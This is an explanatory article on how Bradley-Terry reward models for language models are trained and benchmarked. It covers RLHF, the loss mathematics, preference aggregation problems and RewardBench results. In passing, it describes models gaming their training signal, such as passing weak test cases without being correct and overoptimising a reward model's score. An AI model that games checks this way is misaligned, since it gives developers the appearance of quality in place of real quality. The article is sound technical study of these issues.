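# Open-weight Bradley-Terry reward models: how they are trained and what their benchmark scores show

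## What a reward model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to indicate how good the response is. Developers of language models use this number in place of a human judge, mostly to get better answers from another language model. The number has no natural unit. The reward model learns to assign it by training on comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better.

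*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that recent sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A prompt with two responses and a label showing which one was preferred is called a preference pair. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A reward model trained on many such pairs should score GPT-4's answer higher, and should also rank the responses correctly in pairs that were not in its training data.

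Choosing between these two answers involves judging both accuracy and helpfulness. Ramaphosa took office in 2018, so a program with a list of heads of state could mark the first answer as out of date, but the list couldn't be used to decide whether the advice to check recent sources is helpful or just padding. The label records only which answer the person preferred. They may have chosen it for the name, the courtesy or the length, and a model trained on the label isn't given the reason.

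### Where a program can do the scoring

When a program can check a language model's answers, developers have good reason to use its scores to train the model. This is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where it applies: mathematics, where software compares the result with a known answer or checks a formal proof; code, where unit tests run; factual questions that can be checked against a database; and games, which have a winner. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that a checking program gives the same answer the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. Flattery also does not affect the score. The guide recommends making a task checkable if at all possible.

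*The Hitchhiker's Guide* goes further and calls the absence of reward model error the method's key advantage, though it acknowledges that a solution can pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. This exception is significant because a weak test suite, like a reward model, is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. However, an engineer can read the tests and see what they miss, which nobody can do with a reward model's few billion learned parameters.

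Much of the training for mathematics and code now uses checkable rewards, and the rest still uses learned scores. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, with both. Rules scored the reasoning problems, and reward models trained on preferences scored general helpfulness.

Many of the requests people make of language models have answers that a program can't fully check. For its InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI sorted its customers' prompts by type. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent, and classification and question answering only about 18 percent. These customers were early users of a developer tool, and the mix today is surely different. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach,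 makes friends with a seal and returns home. A program could check that the bear and the seal appear but couldn't tell whether the story was good or dull.

Some reasoning tasks pose similar difficulties. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that areas such as ethical deliberation have no reference answer, so a fabricated but plausible step can look like a valid one. The survey describes rubrics as an emerging remedy. A rubric lists criteria for a specific prompt, and a response earns credit for each one it meets. Rubrics have brought gains in medical reasoning and scientific question answering, but when a program can't check whether a response meets a criterion, a model still has to judge it.

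### The three steps of RLHF

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to get high scores from a learned reward model. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation (here, the prompt) to an action (the response). Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF in three steps that later work has largely kept.

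**Supervised fine-tuning.** About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already follows instructions fairly well, but imitation has two weaknesses. Good examples are expensive to write, and Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also points out that the standard training objective for imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym.

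The contractors next ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI built the reward model from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number as the response's score. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. It follows the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores.

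The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for every policy, including one of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger reward model could become unstable. Their preference labels were noisy, with any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreeing about 73 percent of the time. The labels mostly reflected the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and Ouyang and colleagues state that their training procedure does not align the model to any broader notion of human values.

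**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step no person labels anything. The policy receives a prompt, from a fresh set of 31,000, and writes a response. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy does not train on the raw score alone. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, the quantity it maximises is

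$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy in training gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the model from the first step gives to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting. If training has made some response ten times likelier than it was at the start, that response loses $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, from its score. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The developer sets $\beta$: a large value keeps the policy close to home, a small one lets it chase the score.

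Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. The second purpose matters more here because a reward model learns from a finite set of responses, while reinforcement learning searches for any response that scores well, including responses unlike any in that set, whose scores may be wrong. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy is pushed so hard toward the score that true quality levels off or falls. Another defence is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. OpenAI's procedure allowed for such rounds, although most of its comparisons came from models that had been through only the procedure's first step.

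OpenAI's labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this procedure to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

A developer with preference pairs can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the mathematics of RLHF to train the policy directly on the pairs, with no separate scorer and no sampling during training. It is much simpler to implement, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, acknowledge reports that such direct methods work better in many cases. Liu and colleagues think the choice depends on the circumstances, and that an explicit reward model does better when data are scarce or the assumed model of preferences is somewhat wrong. A separate reward model can also score any response from any source, which makes it useful outside RLHF.

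### Other uses of the score

The simplest of these is best-of-n sampling. A policy writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Neither model's weights change. Each use takes more compute, because generating sixteen responses takes about sixteen times as much as generating one, plus the scoring.

In rejection sampling, the developer also draws many responses to a collection of prompts and has the reward model rank them, but then fine-tunes a model on the best ones. Malik and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 as models trained this way. Data filtering is similar, except that the responses already exist and the developer uses the scores to decide which to keep.

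Reward models can also be used to choose between models or prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to decide which version of the fine-tuned model to carry forward, even though that model's validation loss showed overfitting after one pass through the data. They also used it to choose an introductory text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text, and they chose the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

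These uses have different requirements. Best-of-n requires the reward model to rank a handful of responses to one prompt correctly, and above all to put the best one first. Filtering a dataset with a single cut-off requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Training on pairs does nothing to guarantee this, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Reinforcement learning is probably the most demanding use, because the score has to stay accurate while the policy changes in response to it over many thousands of updates.

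### From closed laboratories to public checkpoints

The method was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward to their choices. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the underlying ideas further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts and released their 64,832 comparisons, and in 2022 InstructGPT extended it to instructions of every kind. This work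 came from well-funded laboratories, and the reward models behind the leading chatbots stayed private. Reward models that anyone could download began to appear in numbers from about 2023, but there was no public benchmark for comparing them until RewardBench came out in March 2024.

A reward model is open-weight if anyone can download its checkpoint, a released set of trained model weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The model is also open-data if anyone can inspect its training data, but many open-weight models are not open-data. A user who has only the weights can run the model on any prompt and response and see the score, but needs the training data to look up whose judgments the model learned from or to check directly whether its training pairs included questions from a public test.

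A published checkpoint usually comes with a ranking accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the reward model gave its highest score to the response known or judged to be best. Public leaderboards sort reward models by this figure. Malik and colleagues, who built one of these tests, warn against simply taking the top-ranked model for reinforcement learning, because they regard high accuracy as necessary for good training but not sufficient. A user choosing a checkpoint therefore needs to know how well its accuracy predicts performance on the intended task, such as picking the best of sixteen answers, cleaning a dataset or training a new policy.

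## The Bradley-Terry loss, step by step

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the statistical model behind these scores in the 1920s, to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it now carries their names. The model gives every item a positive strength $s$, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

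A player of strength 3 should beat a player of strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, $r = \log s$, which can be any number, positive or negative. Putting $s = e^r$ into the formula and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid or logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and only the difference between the scores matters.

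Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect about two dozen justifications for this formula in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. One of the simplest, from 1955, assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds can add up this way for every trio only if each item has a score and the log odds of one item beating another are the difference between their scores.

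Another justification for the model assumes that each item performs at its true level plus a random draw, and that the better performance wins. Draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, lead to the Bradley-Terry model, while draws from a normal distribution lead to the older Thurstone-Mosteller model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to data, so a reward model's errors probably don't come from the exact shape of the curve.

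### From players to responses

Chatbot leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model much as Zermelo did, with language models as the players. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a leaderboard with 130 players and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 matches per player. In preference data for reward models, a response typically appears in only one comparison or a handful, which is too few to estimate a separate strength for it. The estimates are finite only if every group of items has lost at least once to something outside the group, and a response that won its only comparison fails this condition.

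Reward models avoid this by computing the score from the text. A single function $r_\theta(x, y)$, with parameters $\theta$, scores every response $y$ to every prompt $x$, so training on one comparison also changes the scores of similar responses. By 1973, statisticians had a version of this in which a player's strength was a weighted sum of measured features. Reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

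Sun and colleagues prove that such a network recovers the true score differences as the number of comparisons grows, assuming that true quality is a smooth function of a fixed numerical summary of the text. The recovered differences are most accurate for pairs of fairly similar quality, because when one response wins 99.9 percent of the time, a tiny error in the estimated probability causes a large error in the score difference.

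### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the principle of maximum likelihood. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair, $\sigma(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives something to minimise. Averaged over $N$ pairs, the loss is

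$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between two scores as the input.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2.1 and the rejected one 0.9. The difference is 1.2, so the model's probability for the observed label is $\sigma(1.2) = 0.77$, and the loss is $-\log 0.77 = 0.26$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference $d$ is $-(1 - \sigma(d))$, which is $-0.23$ here. The derivative is therefore $-0.23$ with respect to the chosen score and $0.23$ with respect to the rejected score, so training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. Backpropagation uses these two derivatives to compute the gradient for the network's weights.

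Suppose instead that the person had preferred the response that scored 0.9. The difference becomes $-1.2$, the probability of the label falls to 0.23, the loss rises to 1.46, and the push more than triples to 0.77.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the label | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
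| −1.2 | 0.23 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The gradient never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any one mislabelled pair. It also never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same weighting for DPO, where the policy's log-probability ratios replace the reward model's scores. A correctly ranked pair counts the same towards ranking accuracy whether its scores differ by 0.01 or by 3.

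### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The amount added can also vary by prompt. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt, $r(x, y)$ and $r(x, y) + c(x)$ have exactly the same loss on every same-prompt pair, since $c(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. The trained network has some offset for each prompt, but the preference labels can't be used to correct it. If a response to a coding question scores 4 and a poem scores 1, the code may be better than the poem, or the two prompts may just have different offsets.

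Comparisons between reward models have the same problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered it in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. Suppose one model scores two responses 2.1 and 0.9, and another scores them 7.1 and 5.9. The models agree completely about the preference, but a cautious rule that takes the lower score for each response would use only the first model's scores. On a prompt where the offsets were reversed, it would use only the second model's scores.

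Their remedy is a centring penalty, which adds a small multiple of $(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-))^2$ to the loss. For scores of 2.1 and 0.9, the sum is 3.0 and its square is 9. Shifting the scores to 0.6 and −0.6 brings the penalty to zero and leaves the difference at 1.2. This makes ensembles workable, but zero now marks the midpoint of a typical pair of answers to a given prompt, whether both answers are terrible or both are excellent. Developers therefore still can't use one quality threshold for all prompts.

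Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the offsets relative to one another. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons and report that they helped in experiments, though another reward model supplied the labels. Such comparisons seem much harder for a person, who might have to judge whether a poem is better than a bug fix.

**The scale of the scores.** Stretching the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the loss. Suppose 77 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B. The average loss over their labels is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.77$, which means a score gap $d$ of about 1.2. If 95 out of 100 prefer A, the best gap is about 2.9. If all 100 do, there is no best gap, because widening it always lowers the loss further. The scale of the scores therefore depends on how much the labels disagree. If one team of labellers is more consistent than another,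 a reward model trained on its labels will learn wider gaps for the same responses. Most pairs have only one label, so the network has to infer the level of disagreement from similar pairs. If it memorises the labels instead, the gaps keep growing until something, such as the end of training, stops them.

Some developers add a margin $m$, the score difference they want between the chosen and rejected responses, which changes the loss to $-\log \sigma(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) - m)$. With $m = 1$, the pair scored 2.1 and 0.9 has an effective difference of only 0.2, so its loss is 0.60 and its gradient 0.45, about twice the gradient without a margin. Margins make most sense when labellers have also recorded how much better the chosen response was, because the developer can then set a large margin for clear preferences and a small one for close ones. With a margin, however, the score difference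 no longer translates directly into a probability of winning.

### One scale, one order, one judge

Sun and colleagues list what a developer assumes when applying the Bradley-Terry model to human labels. The first assumption is that each response has a fixed true quality. The second is that each labeller judges the quality of each response with a personal bias and picks the one that looks better. The third is that the difference between a labeller's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is the same for every pair. Small examples show how each assumption can fail.

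**One scale of quality.** A label records which answer was preferred but not why, as with the two answers about the South African president. To give each answer a single score, the reward model therefore has to estimate from many pairs how much qualities such as accuracy, courtesy and brevity count relative to one another.

Training data sometimes mix two labelling criteria. Half of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset is labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and nothing in the model's input shows which criterion applies. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52 percent of pairs and the harmlessness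 model in under 4 percent. The combined model fell in between, at 25 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 68 percent, close to the helpfulness model's 73 percent, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three responses, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet A beats B two to one, B beats C two to one, and C beats A two to one. No set of scores can reproduce these results, because the three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each comparison. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this limitation in terms of free parameters. Ten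 responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, and the model has nine free parameters to fit them.

The Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit preferences even when they contain no cycle. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, then under the model A must beat C exactly 90 percent of the time, because the odds multiply. If the true figure were 80 percent, the preferences would still give a consistent ranking, but no set of scores could reproduce all three percentages. This failure is milder than the one caused by a cycle, since the scores can still get the order right.

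**A single pooled judge.** Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they like being told about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, a loss of 1 unit each, while the other 20 percent gain 20 units each. On average, mentioning the grant is worth $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units per user. But four out of five labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer without it higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The scores would be the same even if the grant were worth 2,000 units to the students who need it, because a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly.

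Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, minimizing the loss on pooled comparisons ranks the responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

Borda counts can contradict a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average. B wins 70 percent on average, because it beats C every time and beats A 40 percent of the time. Fitting the loss to these figures gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's and predicts that B beats A 58 percent of the time, when the real figure is 40 percent. Without C in the data,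 A ranks first, so the order of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure from voting theory, where critics of Borda have long complained that it can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head.

Some points mitigate this concern for users of reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average benefit when individual differences amount to random noise of the same kind for every response. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, so a better loss on the same labels wouldn't solve the Pell Grant case in general. And they point out that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could itself be dangerous. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social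 Choice* also relays a caution about the analogy with elections, which have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an endless variety of responses and the pool changes during training. Still, random noise is a poor description of a population that splits by income, and a released score doesn't show whose preferences lost out.

### Is the order enough?

Much of the criticism so far concerns the predicted probabilities, but Sun and colleagues reply that users don't need them. Users want the better response, and a reward model will identify it as long as it ranks responses in order of their true quality, even if the gaps between its scores are wrong. Applying an increasing function to all the scores, such as cubing them, would distort the probabilities without changing which response scores higher.

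On this view, the Bradley-Terry loss is just one way to learn an order. Sun and colleagues offer a simpler one, which splits up the pairs and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response won or lost. The classifier's output before the final sigmoid is the score. In their simulations, this method often did better than the Bradley-Terry loss, except when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

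The reply works for best-of-n sampling, where the size of the winning margin doesn't matter. Sun and colleagues say their argument covers sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, a simple one-step form of reinforcement learning, and they tested it with best-of-500. The reply is a much weaker answer to the problem of the pooled judge. Their theory assumes that a true order exists and that labellers get it right more often than not, but there is no such order when two groups of raters want opposite things.

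Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs more than the order. For the objective in the three-step procedure, the best possible policy has an exact formula, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy's probability for each response is the original probability times an exponential of the score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If three responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to a policy that writes them 9, 24 and 67 percent of the time. A reward model that scores them 0, 1.9 and 2 ranks them in the same order, so both models have perfect ranking accuracy, but the second leads to a policy that writes the middle response 44 percent of the time and the best one only 49 percent.

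Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ideal policy, because it multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which developers tune anyway. But the policy does depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, both within a prompt and across prompts. These gaps reflect how reliably people agreed. A formatting preference that nearly everyone shares can produce a wider gap than a factual error that half the raters missed, and the policy will then change more to fix the formatting than to fix the error.

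As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy concentrates its probability on the top-scoring response, so again only the order of the scores matters. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also weakens.

Developers sometimes change the gaps between scores on purpose. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt and then taking the log of the sigmoid, because raw Bradley-Terry scores treat every improvement alike, whether the response was poor or already excellent. Going from 0 to 1 above the reference then adds 0.38 to the reward, while going from 5 to 6 adds 0.004. The order stays the same, but a policy gains much less from improving answers that are already good. Subtracting the reference first is essential because the arbitrary offset in the raw scores would affect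 a curved transformation, though not a plain sum.

### Variants of the loss

Most alternatives change either the form of the output or the kind of label. The distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the preference pairs but replace the single score with a range of possible scores. In one version the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\tau$ for each response, and the loss is

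$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y^+) - \mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{\tau(y^+)^2 + \tau(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. A response that divides raters can have a high mean and a wide spread, whereas an ordinary reward model would give only one middling number. A cautious developer can then score responses by the low end of the range. Doing so with a version that spreads probability over a set of fixed score levels cut the preference for harmful answers on the jailbreak test to 13 percent. The new loss deserves little of the credit by itself, since the same model scored by its mean chose the harmful answer 32 percent of the time, more often than the standard model.

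Ordinal reward models use a closely related loss. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and the loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen response draws a higher rating than the rejected one. On a three-point scale, for example, the chosen response might have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected one 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response rates higher if it draws a 2 and the rejected one draws a 1, or if it draws a 3 and the rejected one draws a 1 or 2, so the probability is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.63$. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which ratings are continuous and every response has Gumbel noise of the same fixed shape. Preference pairs alone don't give the ratings an absolute meaning, so the method can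 also use labels of good, normal or bad, each tied to a region of the scale.

Regression trains the model on ratings of single responses instead of pairs. Multi-attribute models predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, usually by minimising the squared error, and then combine the predictions into one score. The weights used to combine them can be inspected to see how the model trades one quality off against another. Ratings also give the score a fixed zero, so Eisenstein and colleagues could combine models trained on single-response labels without centring. Minimising squared error leads the model to predict the average rating, which in the Pell Grant case would favour including the information, provided that students with different incomes used the rating scale in the same way. People often use rating scales differently, which is one reason developers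 turned to comparisons. The two kinds of training can be combined, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues for doing so.

Quantile regression, the technique behind the QRM reward models, estimates chosen percentiles of the ratings instead of their average. To estimate the 90th percentile, the loss penalizes a guess that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. This loss is lowest when a tenth of the ratings lie above the prediction. Repeating this for several percentiles shows the shape of the whole distribution, including any split between raters who loved a response and raters who hated it.

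## Training practice and what controlled comparisons found

Most developers still build reward models as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, by taking an instruction-tuned language model (one already trained to answer requests) and replacing its last layer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at each one. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model behind many open reward models, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are about 128,000 possible tokens, so the last layer has more than 500 million weights. The replacement is a linear layer with 4,096 weights. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results to get the score.

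The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the score usually comes from the final token of the response or from an end-of-text marker. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last one can reflect the whole response. The developer runs the network once on each response in a preference pair, and the update normally changes all the weights, including those inherited from the language model.

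Unfinished text is out of distribution for a reward model trained this way. NVIDIA used this in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), its recipe for a family of reasoning models. When a policy reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning, NVIDIA still scored the incomplete text with the reward model. The score was typically low, which discouraged rambling.

### Typical settings

Published recipes differ more in their data than in their settings. The table compares NVIDIA's recipe with three others. Malik and colleagues trained reward models to study how training choices affect scores on their benchmark. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 starting models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of reward models from Skywork AI. The learning rate controls how far each update moves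 the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Recipe | Starting model | Preference pairs | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82,000 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| Malik and colleagues | Llama, Tulu and Qwen models, 7B to 70B | 80,000 to 350,000 | $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 to 3 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 40 models, 0.5B to 10B | Up to 10,000 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |
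| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, 0.6B to 8B | 26 million | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |

The batch size is the number of pairs that contribute to each update. NVIDIA used 256, so a pass through 82,000 pairs took about 320 updates. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also used 256 in their early experiments but switched to 10,240 for the final runs, which saved about 35 percent of the training compute and made no difference to the scores. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens of text, enough for most of their data. Length limits need care because if a response is cut off, the network computes its score in the middle of a sentence.

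### Where the labels come from

Human labels are the most direct evidence of what people prefer. Raters for HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset of 40,000 response pairs, recorded how strong each preference was, from −3 to 3. For its own reward model, NVIDIA dropped the pairs rated 0, where the responses were about equally good, and kept the other 36,000. But people make mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

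An AI judge is a language model that reads both responses and picks one. Judges are cheap enough to label very large datasets. For example, GPT-4o labelled all 270,000 pairs in the preference mix for Tulu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian-language model, describes a tournament in which several language models answer each instruction and compete against others of similar size or type. This presumably keeps the comparisons close, so the reward model learns more than how to tell a large model's response from a small one's.

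When a program can check answers, a developer can pair a correct response with an incorrect one and label the correct one as chosen. The label is as reliable as the check, but it doesn't indicate which answer is clearer or more useful.

Developers can also generate bad responses on purpose. NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite prompts to be slightly off-topic, then had a newer, stronger version of the model answer them. Those answers became the rejected responses to the original prompts, and the weaker version supplied the chosen ones. NVIDIA found it crucial to use the stronger model for the rejected responses, because otherwise the two responses in each pair were too easy to tell apart. It also tried asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

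### The choice of starting model

In the most detailed public comparison of these choices, Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, where most questions require picking the one right response out of four, so random guessing would score about 25 percent.

The best reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B Base, which Meta had trained only to predict text, averaged 64.9 across the benchmark's six domains. The best one trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the same preference data, averaged 72.8. Nearly half of this difference comes from one domain, which covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The score there rose from 54.1 to 76.4, while the mathematics score rose only from 61.2 to 61.7. The pattern was similar for Qwen 2.5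 7B, where starting from the instruction-tuned version raised the average from 68.2 to 73.3.

Ahrabian and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the original RewardBench, using a small dataset of human preferences. Both comparisons included Tulu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute built from Llama 3.1 8B Base, releasing a version after each stage of training. The two columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

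| Starting model | RewardBench 2 score, Malik and colleagues | RewardBench score, Ahrabian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 83.2 |

Both studies found that a model trained only to predict text is the worst starting point for a reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues got their best result from Tulu after supervised fine-tuning, and results declined with each later stage. Malik and colleagues saw no such decline and found a clear lead for Llama Instruct. The studies used different data and different benchmarks, and either could explain the disagreement.

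Each RewardBench 2 figure is the best of several training runs, which favours starting models that got more runs. Malik and colleagues did most of their early tuning on the fine-tuned Tulu model, so Llama Instruct's 4.6-point lead over it is probably not due to extra runs. Smaller gaps are less reliable, because two of their runs from Llama Instruct with the same listed settings scored about a point apart, twice the difference between the Tulu stages.

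Reward models also seem to inherit particular skills from the models they are built on. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored up to 71.6 in mathematics, above the two 70B models in the study, which is consistent with Qwen's own strength in the subject. Larger models scored higher on average, but size did not always make up for a weaker starting point. A reward model built on the fine-tuned 70B Tulu scored 72.2, slightly below the one built on the 8B Llama Instruct.

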